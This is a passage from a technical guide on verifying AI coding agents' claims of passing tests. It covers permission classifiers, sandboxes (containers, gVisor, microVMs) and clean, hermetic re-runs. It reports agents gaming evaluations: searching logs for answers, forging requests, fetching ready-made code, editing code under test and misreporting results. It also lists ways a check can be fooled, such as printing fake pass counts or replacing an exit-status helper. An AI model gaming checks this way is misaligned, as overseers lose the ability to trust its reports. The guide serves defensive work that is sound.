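OpenAI's reviewer for Codex performed similarly. It approved 99.1 per cent of real requests to act outside the sandbox and denied 90.3 per cent of synthetic overeager actions and 99.3 per cent of synthetic prompt injections. Both companies were testing their own products. *Measuring the Permission Gate* independently tested Claude Code's auto mode on deliberately ambiguous requests. Auto mode missed 81.0 per cent of the actions it should have blocked, according to BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*. Some of those misses were file edits inside the project, which auto mode doesn't send to the classifier, but the miss rate was still 70.3 per cent for the kinds of action it does send.

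Trębacz and colleagues write that their reviewer "sacrifices determinism for expressivity" compared with traditional security systems. Anthropic's classifier takes the user's messages into account, so it may allow a command in one conversation and block it in another. That suits an assistant that has to follow its user's wishes, but in a re-run the classifier could treat identical claim records differently. Anthropic also removes the agent's prose from the classifier's input so that the agent's arguments can't influence the decision.

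An allowlist suits a supervisor better than a classifier because verification uses a small, predictable set of commands. The list can also exclude commands that are safe but useless as proof. For example, Claude Code treats `echo`, which prints its arguments, as read-only and runs it without asking, but `echo "12 passed"` would exit with 0 and print the expected output without testing anything. A classifier could still be useful as an extra check that can refuse a listed command but can't allow an unlisted one.

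### Why screening can't replace a sandbox

The acceptance contract can fix the command before work starts, and the supervisor can refuse any command that differs by even one character. With screening this strict, the agent can't insert a hostile instruction into the command's text, so a sandbox may seem unnecessary.

However, the agent can influence the test code that pytest runs. One of its tests might clean up by deleting a directory that the agent wrongly assumed was temporary. The command would still be `pytest tests/test_parse_date.py -q`, as the contract requires. Anthropic acknowledges the same limit in Claude Code, where rules against reading or editing a file don't stop a Python script from opening it.

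The supervisor could extend the screening to the project's code, but Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, limits what this can achieve. The theorem states that if some programs behave in a certain way and others do not, no general procedure can correctly decide from the text of every program whether it behaves that way.

No checker can always tell whether a program will delete a certain file. Suppose one could. For any calculation that doesn't touch the file, we could write a program that performs the calculation and then deletes the file. The program would delete the file if and only if the calculation finishes, so the checker could tell whether any such calculation ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can do this.

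The theorem doesn't rule out judging particular programs. A reviewer can see that a short test only calls `parse_date` and compares two dates. A cautious checker could also refuse everything it can't prove safe, but it would refuse many harmless tests. It would also have to examine the installed packages, since the tests run code from them. With a one-minute time limit, the supervisor can find out what a test does by running it, but it needs a sandbox to do so safely.

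According to the University of Vermont's user guidance, Claude Code itself screens commands against its permission rules before they run, while the operating system's kernel enforces the sandbox whatever the command does. OpenAI relies mainly on the sandbox. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer examined the other 720 and denied 7. Screening is still useful when the sandbox has to allow something risky, such as access to a named service, because it limits which commands get that access.

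### Two harder commands

Suppose the agent had offered `make test` instead. Make is a program that runs shell commands from named recipes in a project file called a Makefile. `make test` parses into two plain words and could match an allowlist rule exactly, but the recipe can use all the shell features that the supervisor's grammar excludes. The supervisor can check whether the agent changed the Makefile and ask a person to review any changes. An unchanged recipe is more reassuring, but it still runs tests that the agent may have edited. The supervisor should therefore allow `make test` only in a sandbox with no network access or credentials, and the person who writes the rule should mark the command's effects as unknown rather than limited to the workspace.

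Suppose the date parser belongs to a website built with the Django framework, and the agent offers `python manage.py migrate && pytest tests/test_parse_date.py -q`. The first part applies pending changes to the structure of the site's database. The supervisor's grammar excludes `&&`, so the supervisor refuses the command. Codex and Claude Code would split the command and judge each part separately, and the result would depend on their rules for the migration. The command doesn't show which database it would change, because the project's settings specify that. If it is the live database, the change may be irreversible. Anthropic's incident log includes an agent that attempted migrations against a production database.

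The supervisor marks the claim as undetermined, because it has no evidence about whether `parse_date` accepts 29 February. Marking it as refuted would penalise a correct fix because the command offered as proof was awkward. The claim is also undetermined when a classifier fails or times out. Claude Code and Codex don't run the action in that case, and a supervisor that does the same has no result to compare with the claim.

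The supervisor should return a reason with the refusal, such as "submit the test command alone". OpenAI recommends that a rule forbidding a command suggest an alternative, and Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex finds an acceptable way forward after more than half of denials. The supervisor also needs to limit retries, because repeated attempts could lead the agent to a gap in the rules. In interactive sessions, Claude Code pauses auto mode and goes back to asking the user after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in total.

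## Containing the command while it runs

Even after screening, `pytest tests/test_parse_date.py -q` may execute harmful code, so the supervisor runs it in a sandbox. The sandbox should allow little more than the test needs.

| Resource | What the date-parser test needs | What the sandbox should deny |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Reading Python, the packages and the project; writing to a temporary copy of the project | Reading home directories and other projects; writing anywhere else |
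| Network | Nothing | All connections, including those to the local network |
| Processes | One Python process, perhaps with a few children | Seeing or stopping outside processes; starting hundreds of new ones |
| System calls | Opening files, allocating memory, reading the clock | Attaching new disks, inspecting other programs, loading code into the kernel |
| Credentials | None | Access tokens, private keys and passwords, including those in environment variables |
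| Time, memory, disk | A few seconds and a few hundred megabytes | More than a minute, or more than a fixed amount of memory and disk space |

Limits on file and network access depend on each other. Anthropic points out that without network limits, a compromised agent could send private keys elsewhere, and without file limits, it could alter system files to gain network access.

Resource limits also have to cover what the supervisor stores. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform on which the AI company DeepSeek trains and evaluates agents. One agent ran `yes`, which prints the same line forever, and the platform saved tens of gigabytes of its output. A supervisor should therefore stop recording output after a set amount, even if the sandbox already limits the disk space available to the tests.

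### How the main mechanisms work

Ordinary programs must go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to use a disk or a network card. Their requests to the kernel are called system calls. Sandboxes differ in which system calls they let through and in which kernel answers them.

A container relies on two features of the Linux kernel. Namespaces give a group of processes its own view of the system, so pytest can access only the directories that the supervisor has placed there, and in an empty network namespace it has no network connection. Control groups track the processes' resource use and limit memory, processor time and the number of processes.

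Code in a container sends its system calls to the host's kernel, which also runs everything else on the machine. A kernel bug can let the code escape or crash the whole machine, even without an attack. Huang and colleagues describe an agent that searched every file from the root directory down and read a special kernel file, which triggered a bug that crashed the kernel.

Seccomp and Landlock, two other Linux features, limit what a process can do through the shared kernel. A seccomp filter checks the type and simple arguments of each system call. It can block new network connections, but it can't check file names, so it can't allow access to the date parser while blocking access to a private key. Landlock can, because its rules specify which directories a process may use. It can also restrict TCP connections, which most internet services use. A process can't lift either restriction once it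 is in force, and its child processes inherit both. The system calls that are still allowed go to the host's kernel.

gVisor, a sandbox from Google, puts a second kernel between the program and the host. This kernel is an ordinary program that imitates Linux. As *Securing Operating Systems Through Fine-grained Kernel Access Limitation for IoT Systems* (2025) explains, one component, Sentry, handles most system calls itself, and another, Gofer, passes file requests to the host. Code that wanted to reach the host's kernel would usually have to find a flaw in gVisor first.

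A virtual machine runs a complete guest operating system, with its own kernel, on simulated hardware. Firecracker creates small virtual machines, called microVMs, with only a few simulated devices. Amazon uses it to run customers' code in its Lambda and Fargate services. The protection a microVM gives the host depends on the program that runs it, the processor's virtualisation features and the part of the host's kernel that manages those features. Because that program makes system calls to the host, *SideKernel* (2026), which presents a microVM sandbox for coding agents on Macs, slightly overstates the protection when it argues that such a design puts the host's kernel out of the agent's reach.

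### Strength, speed and compatibility

Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, compared five products with default settings on one Linux machine. They assumed an operator who, like the supervisor, runs untrusted code on trusted equipment. They ran a trivial command and a heavier Python job 100 times each, and counted the different system calls that each sandbox made to the host. They also tested how many of 14 kernel functions linked to known attacks code inside each sandbox could reach.

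| Engine (product tested) | Kernel that answers the code | Different host calls, light / heavy job | Attack-linked functions reachable |
|---|---|---|---|
| runc container (Daytona) | The host's | 57 / 62 | 11 of 14 |
| gVisor | gVisor's imitation | 33 / 41 | 5 of 14 |
| Firecracker microVM (E2B) | The guest's | 13 / 13 | 7 of 14 |
| libkrun microVM (microsandbox) | The guest's | 22 / 25 | 11 of 14 |
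| Cloud Hypervisor microVM (Arrakis) | The guest's | 5 / 8 | 12 of 14 |

All three microVMs used fewer host calls than the container, but two of them did no better on attack-linked functions. gVisor and Firecracker did better partly because each runs under a strict seccomp filter (gVisor's allows 84 system calls and Firecracker's allows 55). The container product had no such filter by default, so a supervisor could improve its result by adding one.

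Andronchik and Lokhmakov did not replay known attacks, so their figures don't show which of the reachable functions can be exploited. They also decline to combine their measurements into an overall ranking. The figures are a good reason to avoid an unfiltered container, but they don't show that every microVM is adequate.

Start-up time is a fairly minor concern. *Docker Containers vs. Virtual Machines* (2026) cites an earlier comparison in which full virtual machines took seconds to start and containers took milliseconds, but it warns against turning such results into a fixed percentage. According to *Tracekit Box* (2026), Firecracker boots in the low hundreds of milliseconds, which is much less time than a person takes to notice a false report.

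Fetching the container image can take much longer than isolating the process. *Decomposing Docker Container Startup Performance* (2026) cites an earlier finding that kernel-level isolation adds very little delay. Huang and colleagues launched 8,192 containers across ten machines. The job took over 60 minutes when they downloaded complete images first, and about 35 minutes when they loaded only the parts each container used.

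Memory becomes a larger concern when a supervisor runs many checks at once. DeepSeek has run at least 3,200 containers on one machine without problems, compared with at least 800 microVMs. But containers interfere with each other more than microVMs do. *Locked In, Leaked Out* (2025) measured a memory-intensive program while adding a competing program every ten minutes, up to a total of seven. The measured program slowed down as the load grew in an ordinary container, but not in a Firecracker microVM, which sets aside the guest's memory when it boots. On a crowded machine, other people's tests could make a correct date parser exceed its time limit.

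Compatibility is mainly a problem for gVisor. It doesn't implement every system call, so it supports fewer programs than Docker containers do, according to *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025). If pytest or a package needed a missing call, the tests would fail even with a correct parser. Firecracker runs a real Linux kernel and largely avoids this problem. Software for another operating system, such as an Android app, needs a full virtual machine.

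A container inside a virtual machine would suit the date parser. DeepSeek uses this arrangement for its own containers, so code that escapes a container reaches the virtual machine's kernel before it can reach the host's. The supervisor still gets the convenience of container images without relying on a single layer of isolation.

### What Claude Code and Codex use

Coding agents on a developer's own computer mostly use lighter mechanisms. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex on Linux combines seccomp with bubblewrap, a tool that sets up namespaces without administrator rights. On macOS it uses Seatbelt, Apple's built-in sandbox. By default, commands can write only in the workspace and have no network access. Codex also makes the workspace's `.git` and `.codex` directories read-only, which protects the project's history and Codex's own settings. *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox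 Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) describes an earlier Linux version that used Landlock for files and seccomp for the network.

Claude Code also uses bubblewrap on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS, but its sandbox is off by default. When the user turns it on, commands can write to the working directory and a temporary directory, and the list of permitted internet hosts starts empty. Commands can still read most files on the computer, including those that contain credentials, unless the user denies access. An optional seccomp filter blocks Unix domain sockets, which programs on the same machine use to communicate.

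If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it by default, but a setting makes the program exit instead. The default may be convenient for a developer at the keyboard, but a supervisor should use the stricter setting, record an infrastructure error and not run the command.

Hook commands run outside this sandbox, with what Anthropic describes as the user's full access. The TaskCompleted hook that re-runs the date tests would therefore give agent-written test code more access than the agent's own sandboxed commands have, which is the confused-deputy problem again. The hook can avoid this by starting pytest through Anthropic's sandbox-runtime package, which Anthropic says wraps an entire process in the same kind of isolation. The user can also run all of Claude Code in a container instead.

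Neither company claims that these local sandboxes are enough for every purpose. Anthropic's documentation says that sandboxing "is not a complete isolation boundary". OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends running agent-generated code in isolated computing environments such as virtual machines, and using separate ones for workloads that must not share data.

### What has to stay outside

If the supervisor ran in the same container as the tests, a test could stop it, change its comparison rules or write its verdict. Jarmak makes a similar point about recovery, using an incident in which the same failure could reach both a database and its recovery data. She notes that a warning in the agent's prompt would not have reduced what the agent could reach.

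DeepSeek keeps its training and evaluation programs on trusted servers, on a separate network that connects to the sandboxes through a single gateway. Part of the platform still has to run inside each sandbox, and agents searched its logs and communication channels for answers. Some also tried to forge requests. DeepSeek responded with AppArmor, a Linux access-control system whose rules restrict the agent's processes even when they have administrator rights inside the sandbox. Huang and colleagues call these controls a partial remedy.

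The supervisor's credentials should stay outside too. OpenAI's hosted version of Codex makes secrets available during environment setup and removes them before the agent starts. A supervisor can likewise use its token to download private packages and then start pytest without the token.

Some tests have to log in to a service. Claude Code can give a command a placeholder instead of the real credential. A proxy, a program that relays network traffic, runs outside the sandbox and inserts the real credential into requests to approved hosts. This prevents the test from copying the credential, but not from misusing it. A test that can make authenticated requests to a booking system may still be able to cancel bookings, so the credential needs narrow permissions.

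The command must not be able to change the supervisor's copy of the claim record, or a test could replace the expected "12 passed" with whatever it actually printed. The expected output doesn't need to be secret, because the agent wrote it. Hidden tests and reference answers need the same protection from changes and must also be kept secret. DeepSeek uses separate accounts for building environments and running agents in them, and it deletes leftover build data so that answers don't end up in the image.

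The tests must not be able to rewrite their results before the supervisor reads them. If pytest saves the results to a file in the workspace, any code there can replace that file. The supervisor should instead capture the output through a pipe, a one-way connection between processes, and save it outside the sandbox as it arrives. A test can still print misleading text into the pipe, but it can't remove a line that the supervisor has already saved.

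When a process runs on the same kernel as the process that started it, the operating system gives the exit status directly to the parent. In a microVM, pytest runs under a different kernel, so a small helper program in the guest has to report the status to the supervisor. The tests should run as a user without permission to alter this helper. Otherwise they could replace it with one that always reports zero.

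Jarmak would tie the verdict to the version of the verifier and the identity of the environment, as well as to the version of the checked files. Someone who needs to convince an outsider can also sign the record. *Tracekit Box* describes a tool that signs records of agents' actions, using a signing component that the agent can't reach. A signature shows that nobody has changed the record since it was signed, but the record can still contain false test output.

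### Why the network stays off

Blocking network access stops test code from sending files out or interfering with other machines, but only if the block works in practice. In 2026, AI laboratories disclosed that they had connected some test environments to the internet by mistake.

Denying network access can also expose hidden dependencies. Suppose the agent's fix for `parse_date` sends each piece of text to an online date service. All twelve tests would pass with a connection and fail without one. The failure matters because the parser wouldn't work for anyone offline, or for anyone at all if the service closed.

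Even access to package sites can affect what a check measures. DeepSeek can permit the main Python package site while blocking the one for JavaScript. But Huang and colleagues found agents installing newer releases of packages and searching package mirrors for ready-made versions of the code they were supposed to write. The researchers conclude that checking the final output can't reliably show whether an agent solved the task as intended.

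The supervisor can install the declared packages, then disconnect the environment from the network before starting pytest. Codex's hosted version similarly has network access during setup, then runs the agent offline by default.

If a test needs one outside host, an empty network namespace and a proxy can limit it to that host. The namespace is needed because some programs ignore proxy settings. In Claude Code's Linux sandbox, those programs can't connect at all. The proxy is still a weak point because, by default, it filters by the host name the program supplies and doesn't inspect encrypted traffic. Anthropic warns that allowing a broad site such as github.com can open a path for leaking data.

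### When a test needs a service

Suppose one of the twelve tests saves 29 February 2028 in a database and reads it back. With the network off, the test can't reach the development team's database, so a fault in the test can't damage it. The supervisor can instead start a temporary database in the same sandbox and fill it with known data. Claude Code's Linux sandbox supports a version of this, because a command can connect to servers it started but not to those running elsewhere on the machine.

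If an external service, such as a company's holiday calendar, has no local version, a small stand-in program can return recorded responses. This also keeps the service's behaviour the same on every run. When Huang and colleagues compared two ways of preparing sandboxes, they similarly replaced the language model's live decisions with a fixed, recorded sequence of tool calls, so that only the preparation method differed.

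The supervisor or the project's maintainers should record the service's responses, because an agent making the recording may write responses that its code happens to handle. A recording can also become outdated, and a pass then shows only that the code handles responses the service gave in the past.

The last option is to let the test contact the real service, if the acceptance contract names it. This is the most realistic test, but its result depends on the state of the service that day. If the service is down, or no safe substitute exists, the supervisor should return "undetermined".

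### Testing the sandbox before use

A badly configured sandbox looks like a working one as long as the tests do nothing it should block. Running code that deliberately attempts forbidden actions shows whether the sandbox stops them.

Abkin, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this before using their verifier in *Measuring the Energy Cost of Completing Tasks with Quantized Language-Model Agents*. They compared the energy used by agents running on more or less compressed versions of the same model. Automatic checks decided whether an agent had completed each of 29 tasks, so a false pass would have distorted the energy figures.

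The adversarial checks tried to read answer files, move outside the permitted directory, follow links to hidden material and read the parent process's environment. They also tried to write files, create processes, open TCP connections and import forbidden modules. The sandbox had to deny all of these attempts and keep a planted marker hidden. Landlock restricted the processes that ran the code for submitted functions and repository checks.

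Abkin and colleagues also submitted forged success messages and programs that exited early with a successful status. The verifier had to reject both, along with constant answers and answers hard-coded for the visible example. Every check had to give the required outcome before the experiment that relied on it could start.

A sandbox that blocked everything would pass the denial tests, so the verifier also had to accept correct work. For the repair tasks, it had to accept the original version of NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks, and reject the version with a deliberately inserted defect. Jarmak similarly distinguishes between whether a verifier ran reliably on the intended files and whether it can separate good behaviour from bad.

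These checks cover only the attempts that the researchers thought of. Their agents had one narrow tool per task and no general shell, so they had fewer ways to misbehave than a Python test file has. The verifier had another advantage over a strict re-run because it ignored the submitted code's own reports of success and compared its results with independent answers. When the supervisor re-runs pytest, the printed count is part of the evidence, and a test can still print a false count when the sandbox blocks files and connections.

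For the date parser, the supervisor's operator could place a file containing a random string outside the sandbox and run a test that tries to read it. Other tests could try to write beside that file, open a connection, and exceed the limits on processes and memory. All of these attempts should fail, and the twelve ordinary tests should then pass with a parser the operator knows to be correct. The operator should repeat both sets of tests after changing the kernel, the image or the sandbox's settings.

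The operator must launch the probes the same way as real re-runs. In Claude Code, commands that a user types at the shell prompt usually run outside the sandbox, so Anthropic tells users to have Claude run the test commands. In Codex, `codex sandbox linux` runs a chosen command under the Linux sandbox so the operator can see what happens.

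## Starting from a clean environment

A sandbox can block every forbidden action and still give a misleading result if it contains the agent's old workspace. For example, the twelve tests still pass if the undeclared date library is there, because the library breaks none of the sandbox's rules. A clean environment also needs a sandbox. A fresh copy of commit 4e1c9a7 on the supervisor's own disk contains nothing from the agent's session, but without a sandbox, a test in that commit could delete the supervisor's files.

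A clean environment limits how much earlier events can affect the command's result. This differs from containment, which limits the command's effects on everything else, but some measures, such as turning off the network, do both.

### Clean, hermetic and reproducible

An environment is clean if the supervisor built it only from declared inputs, with nothing left over from the agent's session. Declared inputs are those listed in the project or the claim record, such as a commit or a package version. Cleanliness describes only the starting state. A run is hermetic if only declared inputs can affect its result at any point. A test that starts in a clean container and then downloads the latest time-zone rules isn't hermetic, because the rules may change between runs.

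The word "hermetic" comes from work on builds, which turn source code into finished programs. According to *Hermeticity*, in the documentation for the build tool Bazel, a hermetic build system always returns the same output for the same source code and configuration because it isolates the build from changes to the host machine. It downloads specific versions of compilers and libraries and ignores those already on the machine. It also identifies each input by a hash, a fingerprint computed from the input's contents. Zero to Nix's *Hermeticity*, from a guide to the package manager Nix, calls a system "impure" if changes outside its set of inputs can affect the result.

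Reproducible Builds' *Definitions* defines a build as reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can recreate bit-by-bit identical copies of the specified files. OpenSSF's *Reproducible Build* uses "verified" only for a result that someone has independently reproduced. A supervisor does something similar when it re-runs a test.

Bazel's definition combines isolation with identical output, but VirtusLab's *Hermeticity & Sandboxing*, a chapter of a guide to Bazel, treats them as separate properties. The first is that the recorded inputs match the real ones, and the second is that equivalent runs produce stable output. A program can have the first without the second, because parts of it that run at the same time may finish in a different order on each run, even with the same inputs.

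The separation is useful to a supervisor because the two faults show up differently. An undeclared library in the agent's workspace gives the same misleading pass every time, so repeating the run there won't expose it. Unstable output shows up only when the run is repeated, even in a clean environment. The bit-by-bit standard is also too strict for test output, since pytest prints the elapsed time. The Reproducible Builds project doesn't usually require logs to match.

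### How hidden state changes a result

Hidden state is anything that affects the result without appearing among the declared inputs. It can reach the date-parser test in many ways.

| Channel | Example |
|---|---|
| Untracked files | An uncommitted `conftest.py`, which pytest loads automatically, replaces `parse_date` with a corrected version during the tests |
| Caches | The parser saves its answers to disk and returns an old one without running the new code |
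| Installed packages | The parser uses a library that the agent installed but the project doesn't declare |
| Environment variables | `PYTEST_ADDOPTS`, which adds options to every pytest command, excludes the leap-year test |
| Search paths | `PYTHONPATH` points to another copy of the project, so the tests import a different parser |
| User configuration | A file in the agent's home directory makes the installer fetch a modified package from a private server |
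| Running services | The tests connect to a database that the agent started and filled |
| Clock | The parser adds the current year to "29 February", so a test passes in 2028 and fails in 2027 |
| Locale (language and regional settings) | The parser expects month names in the machine's language, so "29 Feb" works in English but not in Finnish |
| Random seeds | The parser tries date formats in an order that depends on a random seed, so "02/03/2028" changes its meaning between runs |

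Programmers often discover such dependencies only when they isolate a program. jvns.ca's *how do nix builds work* (2023) describes compiling paperjam, a C++ program, with Nix. The compiler stopped because it couldn't find `qpdf/QPDF.hh`, a header file that describes the functions of a PDF library. The isolated build had no access to the header files installed on the system, so the build instructions had to include the library's location.

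Nix is designed to make these failures visible. According to its manual, Nix clears the environment variables and sets only the declared ones plus a few of its own. It sets `PATH` to `/path-not-set` so that a shell can't fall back on its built-in default, and `HOME` to `/homeless-shelter` so that programs don't read settings from the real user's home directory. Broda points out in *the build sandbox* that a tool that tries to write to a cache in the home directory then fails, because that directory doesn't exist. Broda recommends correcting the build's declarations rather than changing the sandbox.

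Nix also ensures that the output paths don't exist before a build starts. A supervisor should do the same with result files, because if the acceptance contract requires a JSON file of test results, an old copy could satisfy it even if the new run wrote nothing.

A clean environment doesn't remove bad state that is part of the project. Meiklejohn's *The Test Suite Was the Incident* describes a social app for music fans in which AI agents wrote nearly all the tests. Half of the tests used the same fictional user. When one test recorded that this user had attended a show, another test failed because it expected the show to have exactly one attendee. Each run started with a fresh database but loaded the same test data, so the failure came back every time. In one night, 49 of 168 runs failed, many of them for reasons unrelated to the changes under test.

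The fresh databases revealed a dependency that an older database could have hidden. One migration, a script that updates the database, required a particular user to exist. It failed in the new database because nothing had created that user.

### Two wrong verdicts on the date parser

Hidden state can lead the supervisor to confirm a false claim. If it re-runs pytest in the workspace where the agent installed the date library, it gets exit status 0 and "12 passed". The agent claimed in its record that commit 4e1c9a7 produces this result, but the commit neither contains nor declares the library. In a clean environment, the tests can't import it, so pytest reports an error and the supervisor marks the claim as refuted. The agent can then add the library to the project's declared dependencies and submit a new claim record for the new commit.

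A clean environment can also make a true claim fail. Suppose a script in the project generates `tests/test_parse_date.py` from a table of dates, and Git is set to ignore generated files. The agent ran the script early in its session, fixed the parser correctly and saw all twelve tests pass. The commit contains the fix but not the test file. In a fresh checkout, pytest reports that the file doesn't exist and runs no tests. A supervisor that only compares the results would mark the claim as refuted, even though `parse_date` accepts 29 February.

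The agent can resolve this by adding a line to the claim record:

```
set-up:            python tools/make_date_tests.py
```

The supervisor screens this command like any other and runs it in the clean environment before the tests. The test file then comes from the declared script and table, and anyone with the commit can recreate it.

Set-up steps need a limit, because installing the date library with `pip install` would also make the first example pass. The supervisor could reproduce that result, but people who download the project wouldn't know they had to install the library. A sensible rule is to let set-up steps prepare test material, while everything the parser needs has to appear in the project's list of dependencies.

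### Building the environment

The supervisor can write down the whole starting state before it runs anything. For the original version of the example, in which the test file is part of the project, the record might look like this:

```
commit:      full hash beginning 4e1c9a7
image:       Python image, identified by its SHA-256 digest
variables:   PATH, HOME, LANG=C.UTF-8, TZ=UTC, PYTHONHASHSEED=0
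packages:    requirements.lock
set-up:      none
tests:       maintainers' copy, identified by its hash
```

It then builds the environment in this order:

1. **Fix the commit.** The supervisor records the full hash, because a short one can become ambiguous as the project grows.

2. **Check it out afresh.** It copies the commit into an empty directory. Tidying the agent's workspace is riskier, since `git clean` normally leaves ignored files in place. A fresh clone also omits the agent's local Git settings and hooks, which are scripts that Git runs automatically.

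3. **Start from an image pinned by digest.** An image's name and version label can refer to different contents next month. Its digest is a hash of the contents, so it always identifies the same image.

4. **Set a short, explicit list of variables.** The supervisor passes on nothing from its own environment or the agent's. It chooses the locale, time zone and hash seed, and points `HOME` to an empty directory. Fixing the seed makes the run easier to repeat, but it can hide a bug that appears only with other seeds. A container normally uses the host's clock, so the supervisor also records when the run took place.

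5. **Install from a lockfile.** A lockfile lists the exact version of every package, including those that other packages need, and often a hash of each download. Without one, the installer may choose a newer release than the agent used. Any declared set-up step runs next, and then the supervisor disconnects the network. Nix makes a similar distinction. According to NixOS Wiki's *Nix (package manager)*, sandboxed builds have no network access outside the functions that fetch inputs.

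6. **Restore the tests and their configuration from a trusted copy.** This happens after installation because a package's installer may run code that changes files. The supervisor replaces the whole test directory, since overwriting only the known files would leave an extra `conftest.py` in place.

7. **Run the command** in the sandbox.

8. **Discard the environment**, keeping only the record, the output and the exit status.

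The configuration in step 6 can be awkward to restore. In many Python projects, `pyproject.toml` contains both the pytest settings and the list of dependencies. Restoring the old file could remove a dependency that the fix needs, while keeping the new file could let the agent exclude a test. The supervisor can restore just the pytest settings, or ask a person to review any change to them.

Bazel's documentation similarly recommends finding hidden dependencies by running the build in a container that holds only the checked-out source and an explicit list of tools. Anything else the build needs then causes an error.

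Rebuilding everything for each check takes time, so the supervisor may want to save the environment after step 5 and reuse it. This went wrong in Meiklejohn's project. Each of eight parallel test jobs replayed more than 900 database migrations, and an agent tried to replace this with a saved copy of the finished database. But the existing migration program had been tolerating or skipping old migrations that no longer worked. Preparing the copy also took about eleven minutes, compared with about thirteen for a complete test run before the change. The agent merged the change after its check had failed, and another change reversed it a minute later.

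Meiklejohn still thinks a saved database could work if the project can reliably build it from scratch. For the date parser, the supervisor should save only environments that it built from declared inputs, and build a new one whenever the image, the lockfile or a set-up step changes. It should never save an environment after running the tests in it, because the tests may have left files behind.

### Replaying an agent's set-up

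Writing the set-up instructions for an unfamiliar project can be much of the work. In *HerAgent*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2026) present an agent that prepares projects so that their code can run. It groups commands into blocks, such as installing system packages or preparing the test tools. After each block, it runs a check and saves the state of the container. If a block fails, the agent tries a repair in the live container. If the repair works, the agent writes it into the block's script and runs the revised script from the last saved state.

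After every block has passed, HerAgent replays the complete sequence in a clean container, using only the saved scripts and their checks. It accepts the set-up only if the replay succeeds. The replay is meant to catch set-ups that depend on temporary environment variables, manual changes of directory, cached packages or commands that the agent ran but never wrote into the scripts.

Li and colleagues tested several versions of the design on 54 projects from SetupBench, a collection of set-up tasks, to find out which parts mattered. Each version used GPT-5.4 and had three attempts per project.

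| Version | Worked in the live container | Worked in the clean replay | Passed the benchmark's own check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete HerAgent | 96.3% | 96.3% | 90.7% |
| Single commands in place of blocks, with repairs written back | 88.9% | 87.0% | 77.8% |
| Blocks, without writing repairs back | 66.7% | 37.0% | 25.9% |

When the agent didn't write its repairs back, 36 projects worked in the live container but only 20 worked in the clean one. Someone who checked only the live containers would have accepted 16 set-ups that couldn't be rebuilt from the scripts. The version that ran single commands lost hardly any projects in the replay, so writing down the repairs seems to matter more there than grouping the commands into blocks.

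Li and colleagues deliberately removed the recording, so the 16 lost projects don't show how often ordinary agents fail to record a step. A replay can also succeed when the project doesn't work. HerAgent writes the checks for its own blocks, and even the complete version replayed three projects that then failed the benchmark's check.

The remaining failures show that declarations tend to leave out some dependencies. Li and colleagues classified 904 failure records from their main experiments. Missing or incomplete dependencies accounted for 45.6 per cent, and conflicts between dependencies for another 17.5 per cent. In one case, the Python package `sounddevice` was present but couldn't find PortAudio, a system library it needs. A lockfile for Python packages wouldn't normally list such a library, so the container image or a set-up step has to provide it.

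HerAgent writes its setup instructions as it works, while Shi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *From Software History to Executable Regression Tasks*, recover them afterwards from the record of an agent's session. Their system, EReg-Factory, looks for pairs of commits in which one introduced a bug and a later one fixed it, then runs the tests that changed with the fix on both versions. An agent first has to get each old version running, which may involve installing packages, setting variables and building parts of the project.

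A separate program, the environment replayer, then repeats the experiment without the agent. It starts a fresh container at the target commit, extracts the set-up commands from the session record, and runs them in the same order with the same settings. It applies changes to test files separately, as a patch. It identifies the right test command by comparing the agent's final report with what the agent ran, so that it doesn't replay an earlier trial. If a package is missing, the replayer installs the version recorded in the agent's environment and runs the same test command again. It doesn't change the program under test.

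Shi and colleagues started with 522 candidate pairs from eleven Python projects. The tests ran on both versions for 394 pairs, and 172 passed the final review. Of the 350 rejected pairs, 62 had environment or execution problems. That figure combines failed set-ups, failed replays and missing records, so it doesn't show how often a set-up worked for the agent and then failed in the fresh container.

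Recovering the set-up from the session works well for old commits whose dependencies nobody maintains. It works less well for checking the date parser, because the session record would include the command that installed the undeclared library. The replayer would install the library again, and all twelve tests would pass. The supervisor can use the record to identify what may be missing from the project's declarations, but shouldn't treat everything in it as a declared input.

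### When the task required new tests

Restoring tests from a trusted copy causes a problem when the agent was supposed to write tests. Suppose the original file had eleven tests and the agent added one for 29 February. If the supervisor restores the original file, pytest prints "11 passed" and the agent's prediction of "12 passed" looks false. If the supervisor keeps the agent's file, the agent has written part of the evidence for its own claim and could have weakened the other eleven tests.

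The supervisor can run both versions of the tests in separate clean environments. The original eleven tests show whether the fix broke anything they cover. The agent's version shows whether the claimed command gives the claimed result. The supervisor should report the results separately so a reader can tell which tests came from the agent.

This works if the agent only added tests, but sometimes an old test is wrong. One of the original eleven might require `parse_date` to reject "2028-02-29", a valid leap day, and a correct parser would fail it. The supervisor can't tell from the files whether the agent corrected a mistake or removed an inconvenient test. Whoever decides what the parser should do has to approve the edit, and the claim is undetermined until they do. The approved file then becomes the new trusted copy.

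Shi and colleagues distinguish a test's meaning from its supporting material. When their agent moves a test to an older version, it may adapt helper functions, test data and configuration so that the test can run. It may not edit the program or change the test's inputs, assertions, expected results, parameters or the conditions under which pytest skips it. A model acting as a judge checks whether the agent followed these rules, and EReg-Factory rejected 64 candidates because agents had edited the program under test, bypassed required tests or misreported results. The agents did this despite explicit instructions, which is a good reason to restore files by program rather than just ask the agent to leave them alone.

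Shi and colleagues also asked agents to write new tests for 83 known bugs. A test succeeded only if it failed on the faulty version, passed after a validated repair, and gave the same results when repeated. Failures to import the code or load the test didn't count as failing on the faulty version. The best combination of agent and model succeeded for 64 bugs (77.1 per cent). The agents had a description of the correct behaviour and the change that caused the bug, so even an author who knows a lot about a fault can write a test that doesn't reliably distinguish the faulty code from the repaired code.

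### Work that begins from leftovers

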